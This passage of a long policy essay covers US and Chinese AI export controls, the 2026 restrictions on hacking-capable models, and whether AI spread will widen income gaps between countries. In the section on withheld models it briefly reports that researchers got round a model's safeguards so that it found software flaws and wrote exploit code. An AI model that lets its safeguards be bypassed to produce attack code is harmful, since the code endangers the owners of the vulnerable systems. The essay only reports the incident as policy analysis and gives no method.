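The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring licences to export advanced chips to nearly every country. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt, while most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the rule also covered the weights of closed models, which would have given Washington a standing way to keep the best models at home.

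Days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for companies to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. It argued that they would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment going to China |
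| October 2023 | Stricter limits that cover Nvidia's altered chips |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule: licences almost worldwide, and controls on closed model weights |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops enforcement of the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for some chips going to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies' foreign branches still need licences |
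| November 2026 | New limits on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies |

In January 2026 the US government loosened its chip export policy towards China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 had been presumed refused, but are now reviewed case by case. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, send the chips for testing in the United States and guard against unapproved remote use.

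In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). China can also restrict this trade. In 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it again.

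A licence requirement for Chinese companies' branches in other countries has been in force since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, confirmed in guidance in May that the requirement still applies after the end of the diffusion rule.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese substitutes

Chips are small, valuable and hard to trace, so some reach China without a licence. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because most of the trade is hidden. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. Smuggling 140,000 chips a year could supply several large training runs but not a whole country's demand.

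The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) dates the American investigation of Megaspeed to 2024. If the suspicion is right, even a small share of $12 billion in chips would provide a lot of computing power, and enforcement took years to catch up.

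China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend chip. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, because Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC made for an intermediary without knowing they were for Huawei. That stockpile was a one-off, and shortages of advanced memory also limit production.

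Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In 2025, SemiAnalysis compared a 384-chip Huawei system with a 72-chip Nvidia system. The Huawei system had about two-thirds more computing power but used roughly four times as much electricity, or about 2.4 times as much per calculation. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries because it builds power stations quickly, but the number of chips it can make still limits this approach.

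The controls have caused the longest delay in manufacturing. In 2023, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, supplied Huawei with a phone chip made using the kind of process TSMC had introduced in 2018. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to a machine whose chips were on sale.

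The delay in AI models is much shorter. One can estimate it by comparing the gap in compute with and without controls:

added delay in years = ln(gap with controls ÷ gap without them) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute and would have had a third without export controls. If training improves twelvefold a year, the controls added about six months to their lag. The one-third is a guess, and the true figure depends on how much Chinese companies would have spent on American chips.

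The effect of chip controls goes beyond a six-month gap in the quality of the best model. A country short of chips can train an excellent model and still be unable to run enough copies for all its companies. Chip controls may therefore limit how much work AI does in China more than they limit how capable it is.

This delay cost American companies sales. Nvidia made about $17 billion of sales in China, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the year to January 2025. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 chip to China that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Economists at the New York Fed found that when Chinese customers came under export controls, their American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent on average, a combined loss of $130 billion. Few of those suppliers found replacement customers elsewhere.

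China also controls some scarce inputs, and has used them to retaliate. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It later suspended the ban.

### Where the data centres are, and who runs them

Most AI chips are in the United States and China. The available counts measure different things, but the United States leads in every count that lists the two countries separately.

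| Count, 2025 | What it measures | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing power of known AI clusters, by location | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| University of Oxford | AI computing hubs that outside customers can use, by operator's home country | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| Microsoft | All data-centre capacity, by location | 86% together with China | 86% together with the United States | 14% |

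Epoch AI's figures cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese clusters are probably harder to find. Microsoft's figures include data centres that store email and stream films. The Oxford count weights small and huge hubs equally, which may make China's position look stronger than it is.

The Oxford researchers found that only about one country in six hosts an AI computing hub. American companies ran 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Many American-run hubs are abroad, so a government can have a large AI data centre on its territory without controlling the company that runs it.

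Local ownership doesn't remove the dependence either. In November 2025 the US government authorised state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. The Gulf states had the money, land and electricity, but still needed American permission to buy the chips.

### Renting compute and owning it

An owner can keep using chips until they wear out, even if the seller refuses to supply more, while someone who rents them can lose access within hours. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. It did so after the European Union placed sanctions on the refiner, although India had imposed none. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

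For a country under export controls, however, renting has a big advantage. Training a model takes months, and the developer can then copy the weights onto a few hard drives and take them home. Renting 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, would cost $54 million at $2.50 an hour. Buying the same chips would cost $400 million at $40,000 per chip, including servers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. A ban on exporting chips to China did not prevent this, because the chips were never sent there.

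TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading chip could still rent time on one abroad. The United States moved to restrict such rentals only in November 2026, four years after the first chip controls. According to ChinaTechNews, the new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies from countries under American arms embargoes. Johnson adds that data centres must investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners.

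The US chip rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so nobody can yet measure how much it delays Chinese developers. It also restricts buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, who now need licences for advanced chips because the Commerce Department thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from there. About 600 million people live in those five countries, none of which is under an arms embargo. A control meant to confine technology to one side can therefore also limit how widely change spreads among countries it doesn't target.

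### Models that companies and governments held back in 2026

In the same year, companies and the US government restricted several of the strongest models, mainly because they could be used for hacking. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a criminal break in.

| Model | Who could use it during the restriction | Length | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, about 200 from June | No general release | Anthropic |
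| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody | 19 days in June and July | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | At first about 20 companies | 13 days in June and July | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved security and life-science organisations | Since 9 November | Anthropic |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

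That restriction depended more on a company's judgement about who could be trusted than on national borders. It was also expected to be temporary, because Anthropic thought many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By September, after only five months, Zhipu AI's open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers.

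The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

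The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the order kept from foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

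Two weeks later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time that Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied and gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. But it said that this shouldn't become the normal procedure, because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). After government testing, OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

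The restriction on Mythos 5.2 is different because it has no announced end. The public can use its twin, Fable 5.2, without the full hacking and biology abilities. On 30 November Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work, as Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes. So a model can be on sale almost everywhere while only a short list of customers gets its most sensitive abilities, a difference that a survey of AI use would miss.

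Other models have never been released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people about the widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. Some employees thought certain models were too powerful ever to release. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't tell how far behind the publicly available ones are.

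### Companies' bans and China's proposal

Some companies refuse customers from certain countries. OpenAI blocked programmers in China from its models in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell there either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Anthropic says this has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The bans hindered ordinary Chinese customers more than determined rivals, since Chinese developers used false accounts to collect answers from Claude. They also left the Chinese market to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

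China is preparing its own controls. In October 2026 its government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export with approval, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover AI agents for defence and models trained on the most sensitive national data. The commerce ministry's reasons included preventing misuse and, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports, national security.

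An AI model would count as restricted if it used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would still allow exports of some of China's best models. Rong Zhihui gives examples in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* (2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that limit and would not be exempt, because Baidu has kept its weights private.

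The draft also does not cover use over the internet. A bank in Jakarta could keep sending questions to ERNIE in China but would need Chinese approval to install it on its own servers. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign users would go from running their own copies to relying on online access, which Beijing could then cut off.

China has already shown that it will block the sale of an AI company, even one that has left the country. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Blocking such sales may keep some technology in China, but it also gives founders a reason to start their next company somewhere else.

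### A lasting lead or faster substitutes

People who favour export controls think the controls have created a lead that China can't close soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. Complaints from rivals are also good evidence that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

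Critics think the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, so they had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. In the first half of 2025, revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, was more than forty times what it had been a year earlier, though from a very low base. Huang had a reason to call the controls a failure, since Nvidia wanted permission to sell in China, but nobody disputes that Chinese chipmakers gained customers.

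Both can be right, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei a protected market, while a ban on chipmaking equipment stops it from making enough chips to supply that market. As long as the equipment ban holds, the chip ban deprives China of a lot of computing power and doesn't help Huawei much. If Chinese firms learn to make the equipment, the protected market will help them.

It is also hard to know how much of China's effort the controls caused. China set up its first national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls, and had long wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers. The controls probably sped up an effort that would have happened anyway.

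The equipment controls seem to offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks for the states that impose them. They have held China back by about five years in manufacturing, and the main cost has been lost sales for a few firms. Controls on finished chips have probably gained months, with greater drawbacks. Restrictions on American models have gained weeks to months so far, and the order against Fable 5 may have gained no time at all. None of these measures has confined the change to one state, since Chinese companies still make models that much of the world uses. But the supply of the best AI does depend on the continuing consent of a few governments.

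### What a withheld model would have to do

A delay of six months matters only if the owner can use that time to gain something that lasts after rivals catch up. For ordinary economic growth, the lasting gain is roughly

lasting advantage = extra growth per year × years of delay

Suppose a state keeps a model to itself for half a year, and the model adds 3 percentage points to the annual growth of the state's economy. The economy ends up about 1.5 percent larger than it would have been. When rivals get an equally good model, they grow at the faster rate too and remain about 1.5 percent behind. To gain a 10 percent advantage in half a year, the state would need about 20 points of extra growth a year, which is close to explosive growth.

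Even that assumes the whole economy uses the model. A model kept inside a laboratory adds little to national output. If the owner supplies it to millions of domestic firms and workers, foreigners can use stolen accounts or buy access from a customer. Anthropic's experience in June suggests how hard it is to separate users by nationality.

Scientific discoveries might not give a lasting advantage either. If a withheld model designs a better battery, a rival's equivalent model may design a similar one six months later. To keep its lead, the first model's owner would need to use the discovery to build factories, or something else that takes years to copy, before then.

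In hacking, a lead of a few months, or even weeks, could matter even if it had no effect on growth. The flaws that Mythos Preview's partners found would have been very useful to an attacker who had them first. A state could use such flaws to steal weapon designs or gain hidden access to another country's power grid, and its rival would not undo the theft by getting the same model later.

AI research is the other use whose benefits could outlast the delay. To keep its lead, the owner would have to use the withheld model to help build a better one before rivals matched the first, and then repeat this with each new model.

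## Which countries gain income when AI spreads

Restrictions have so far kept little AI from the rest of the world, but a country can use a technology without gaining much income from it. Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, while incomes there have fallen further behind. The average income in today's rich Western countries, a group that here includes Japan, was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Historians call the widening of this gap the Great Divergence.

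### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri tried to explain the divergence with data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They measured when a technology arrived in a country separately from how much of it the country went on to use. For each country they plotted the use of a technology over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to GDP. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply and then flattening. A late start shifts the curve to the right, which gives the adoption lag, and lighter use shifts it down, which gives what they call the intensity of use.

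| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years | Intensity of use in the average country (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank faster outside the West than inside it, so arrival dates converged. But the gap between the West and other countries in how intensively they used new technologies widened. For each year later a technology was invented, its intensity of use outside the West was 0.5 percent lower relative to the West, which compounds to about 40 percent over a century.

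Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model to see how much divergence they would produce. In the model, the income ratio between the West and the rest grew 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival and light use of technology mattered about equally in the 19th century, but Comin and Mestieri conclude that the 20th-century divergence came from light use. When they held intensity of use at its pre-industrial level, the ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

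Poverty could itself cause light use of a technology, since poor people buy fewer cars. Comin and Mestieri allowed for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they let demand rise faster than income, technology still accounted for 67 percent of the divergence in incomes. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. A bigger limitation is that they don't know why intensity of use diverged. The cost of the equipment doesn't explain it, and the quality of institutions, an obvious candidate, has converged.

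Newer technologies may have broken the pattern. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the analysis for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, with six more technologies. For technologies invented after 1990, poorer countries are closing the gap in intensity of use, and for 4G mobile networks they are 35 percent ahead of rich ones. But the only post-1990 technologies in the data are three generations of mobile network, and the figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal as a user, even people without a phone. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* points out that growth rates in rich and poor countries have also converged since the 1990s, but much of that is due to China's growth, which had many causes besides new technology.

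The share of people who have opened an AI chatbot is closer to a measure of whether AI has reached a country than of how intensively people there use it. Historically, measures of arrival have been the least informative about which countries get richer.

### Technical books in Japanese

Japan industrialised, unlike most other countries far from Europe. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that it did so once its people could read about how the machines worked.

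The timing of Japan's industrialization is hard to explain on most other accounts. Japan opened to free trade in 1858 and got a reforming government in 1868, yet in 1883 unprocessed goods still made up 80 percent of its exports. Over the next 13 years, the share of manufactures tripled to about 60 percent.

Juhász and her co-authors searched library catalogues in 33 languages to find out what technical books people could have read. In 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could choose from 71. People who read only Japanese were no better off, and translators could not start right away because Japanese lacked words for much of the machinery. The Japanese government produced a dictionary of technical terms and then paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than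 Japanese.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Cotton manuals share much more vocabulary with the patents than charcoal manuals do, so new British knowledge was more useful to a cotton mill than to a charcoal burner. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure (a typical distance from the average), exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910. Productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. Japan showed no such pattern before 1890, and neither did other poor regions, which had few technical books in their own languages.

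This evidence comes only from Japan, where a lot else changed in those decades. Comparing industries helps with this problem, because there is no obvious reason why a new central bank or railway would have most helped the industries closest to British patents. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to written knowledge may have been necessary but not sufficient, which fits the failure of the Burgundy ironworks despite its English engineers.

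A language model can explain a loom or a water pump in Swahili for a few cents, which is roughly the service that the Japanese government had to organise. This may matter less now than it would have in 1870, because technical instructions are already much easier to find and a mill in a poor country may need reliable electricity and credit more than manuals.

### How AI could widen the gaps

A country that rents AI pays the AI's owner every month, and if few suppliers compete, those payments can exceed what the country gains. For this reason, imported AI raised productivity but lowered national income in the case of the $95 million service.

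AI could also take away the usual way out of poverty. South Korea and China both began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and used the earnings to buy better machines. Suppose a garment worker costs $1,000 a year in Ethiopia and $40,000 in the United States, and a robot that does the same work costs $10,000 a year in either country. Ethiopia is still the cheaper place to sew shirts. If the robot's cost falls to $800, it will be cheaper than a worker even in Ethiopia, and the factory will go wherever electricity is cheap and customers are close. Ethiopia would therefore keep most of its advantage for years and then lose it quickly. Shipping costs would make this happen sooner, because shirts sewn near customers cost less to deliver.

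This has not yet happened on a large scale. Adidas opened heavily automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the late 2010s, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. The robots in those factories were much less capable than the ones companies are building now, so the episode is only weak reassurance.

Service exports look more exposed, because AI is better at office work than at sewing. In 2024, call centres and other outsourced office work employed about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and earned some $38 billion, around 8 percent of the country's GDP. If an American company replaces its Manila call centre with an American AI service, the Philippines loses that income even if it imports no AI. The savings go to the company, its customers and the AI supplier.

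The best-known workplace study of generative AI took place largely in Philippine call centres. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-service agents for an American software company as it gradually gave them a program that suggested replies. Agents with the program resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, and the best hardly improved.

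That helps new agents, but the benefit to the country is less clear. If the number of calls stays the same, a 15 percent rise in productivity means the company needs 13 percent fewer agents. The program in the study needed a person to send each reply. Current models can handle many conversations alone, so the study is a poor guide to what happens next.

### How AI could narrow them

Expertise is scarcest in poor countries, so cheap expertise from AI should be worth most there. In 2025, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested an AI system that checked clinicians' decisions, covering almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, patients did not clearly recover better, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

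The World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in 2024 in which pupils worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The pupils in the comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain probably came from the additional teaching.

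A more worrying result comes from a trial in Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, it had no effect on their businesses. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. The adviser ran on GPT-4, and a better model might give better advice, but someone would still have to judge which advice to follow.

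Countries may divide in a similar way. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, distinguish AI that helps skilled workers and capable firms from AI that makes new technology cheaper for everyone to adopt. AI of the first kind would help countries that are already ahead. They are particularly concerned about economies below a threshold of human capital, the skills people need to learn and use a technology. For these countries they recommend AI that reduces the cost of learning and using new technology, since access alone may achieve little.

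### What economic models predict

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have modelled these forces for the whole world. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) has the gloomier result. Its model has a rich country and a poor one, and treats AI as a kind of capital, "robots", that can readily replace workers. In the model, the only basic difference between the countries is that the rich one has higher total factor productivity.

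A difference in productivity is enough to make the incomes of rich and poor countries diverge. Higher productivity means higher wages, so the rich country saves more by using robots and starts out with more of them. It therefore gains more when robots improve. Investment there also becomes more profitable, which draws capital out of the poor country and lowers the poor country's GDP for a time.

In an extended version, robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper, so a country that exports them has to sell more to pay for the same imports. Its GDP may fall permanently. In that case, step 4 of the argument fails completely, because the poor country is worse off than it would be without the robots. But this result requires machines that replace unskilled labour in general, and machines have made the least progress in physical work.

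Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect smaller changes. They estimate each country's productivity gain from three things:

- **Exposure:** how much of its work AI could affect. About 60 percent of jobs are highly exposed in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.
- **Preparedness:** whether it has the skills, digital networks and institutions to use AI.
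- **Access:** whether it can get the chips, data and software.

In the high-growth scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4 percent over ten years and American GDP by 5.6 percent. In the low-growth scenario, the gains are 1.3 and 1.9 percent. Advanced economies gain about twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the United States gains more than three times as much as they do. Better preparation narrows these differences but doesn't remove them.

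Every group of countries gains in the two main scenarios, though the income gaps between them widen slightly. If the United States gains 5.6 percent and a poor country gains 2.5 percent, an income ratio of 25 to 1 becomes just under 26 to 1. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output, so it would receive roughly 36 percent of the gains, which is more than its share of output but well under half.

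These numbers are small because Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity only modestly. They also measure GDP, which includes profits that leave the country. The model doesn't explicitly include unemployment, so it leaves out cases like a Filipino call-centre worker who loses a job and can't find another.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more alarmed. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) announced a report arguing that, unless governments act, AI could undo the recent narrowing of gaps between countries because they start from such different positions. Its Asia-Pacific chief economist, Philip Schellekens, was firmer at the launch, saying that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report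 warns* (2025).

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* also finds that most AI users already live in developing countries, but those countries may not receive most of the gains.

A month later, the White House Council of Economic Advisers also asked, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), whether a revolution as large as the industrial one would bring a second Great Divergence. The United States expects to come out ahead, and the paper sets out how the administration hopes to secure American dominance. The Council agrees with UNDP that many developing countries have recently been catching up, so a second divergence would reverse the current trend.

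Investment figures suggest that rich countries could also diverge from each other. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union. But investment is a weak guide to which countries will earn the income, because most American spending on AI equipment goes to imports, which already bring income to Taiwan and South Korea.

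The Council of Economic Advisers also lists estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Alonso and colleagues estimate 4.7 to 19.5 percent for the United States, with the high end coming from the case in which AI replaces unskilled labour. A poor country may lose permanently in that same case. The Council does not analyse AI that could do every human task, which could make the differences enormous.

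### The arithmetic of a fixed lag

Even if poor countries followed exactly the same path as rich ones, faster growth would widen the gap. Suppose a country always has the income that the leader had some years earlier. Then

follower's income ÷ leader's income = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^L

where g is the leader's growth rate and L is the lag in years. A country 20 years behind a leader that grows by 2 percent a year has about two-thirds of the leader's income. If the leader grows by 20 percent a year, the same lag leaves the follower with less than 3 percent.

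Follower's income as a percentage of the leader's:

| Leader's growth per year | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 | 82 | 67 |
| 5% | 78 | 61 | 38 |
| 10% | 62 | 39 | 15 |
| 20% | 40 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 27 | 7 | 0.5 |

The follower's income falls relative to the leader's for as long as the lag lasts. After the leader speeds up, the follower keeps growing at 2 percent a year for 20 years, then grows at 20 percent a year and becomes 38 times richer over the next two decades. Its people would then be better off than anyone alive today, but with a tiny fraction of the leader's income. This growth would be one of the best things that ever happened to their living conditions, but the gap could be disastrous for the country's power, which depends on relative income.

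At 20 percent growth, the follower would have to cut its lag to just over two years to keep two-thirds of the leader's income. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than that, but the lag in the formula is in income, so it also includes the time a country takes to build power stations, train managers and replace machines.

### Coefficient Giving's model

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to the developing world. Its model divides the economy into tasks that either machines or people do:

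output = (machines ÷ f)^f × (workers ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on the number of machines, and a shortage of workers no longer slows growth. The central scenario makes four main assumptions:

- The leading economies, including China, automate almost everything over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
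- A fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year.
- Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.
- The comparison runs for 25 years and covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200.

At the end of the 25 years, average income in these countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The simple formula gives a similar figure, 19 percent, for a ten-year lag at 18 percent growth. In today's money, the lost income is about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion.

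In 1800, British income per head was about 5 times Mali's, and it is now about 25 times. Another fivefold shortfall would raise that to about 125 times.

The ten-year lag is partly a judgement based on Comin and Mestieri's data. The model also offers a way to calculate it:

lag = years for the cost of machines to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The logarithm gives the number of times the cost of robots must halve before a low-wage country has reason to follow a high-wage one in buying them. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Labour is 32.5 times as expensive in Seattle, which is about five halvings. If the cost of robots halves every three years, Lilongwe has a reason to buy them about 15 years after Seattle does. Allen gives the same explanation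 for why the spinning jenny spread in Lancashire and not in France.

The result depends heavily on AI automating physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that if AI automates only mental work, the result matters much less, and poor countries with many young workers could specialise in physical goods for export. Automating only mental work is closer to what machines can do now. The assumed 18 percent growth is also far above most economists' forecasts.

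On the other hand, assuming a fixed lag may understate how far behind poor countries will fall. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many never completed earlier transitions. Electricity still doesn't reach everyone, more than a century after the first power stations. Countries that did catch up usually started with low-wage exports, and automation could remove that starting point. The reply to his comment says that the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

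AI might also shorten the lag, for example by giving a Nigerian chemical plant the expertise of engineers it can't hire. Coefficient Giving thinks this effect is real but too weak to overcome high interest rates, low wages and unreliable electricity. It also expects richer countries to buy more minerals and holidays from poorer ones, though not enough to close the gap. Nobody has measured any of these effects for AI that could automate a whole economy, so the balance between them is a guess.

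After the 25 years, the income gap between rich and poor countries depends on whether AI's boost to growth lasts. If the boost eventually fades everywhere, it fades later in poor countries than in rich ones, so poor countries catch up again. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stays at its new size unless poor countries start to grow faster than the leaders, which is easier when growth comes from ideas they can copy than from machines they have to buy.

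### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Among the leading powers, too, the country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a general-purpose technology matters mainly through its effect on all the other industries, an effect that takes decades. This differs from a common view that a state rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting its profits. In Ding's account, the state that gains most spreads the technology through its whole economy, which depends more on having many ordinary engineers than a few brilliant ones.

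| Period | New industry that attracts most attention | What Ding thinks mattered more | Country that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Cotton | Iron machinery in many trades, and mechanics who could build and adapt it | Britain |
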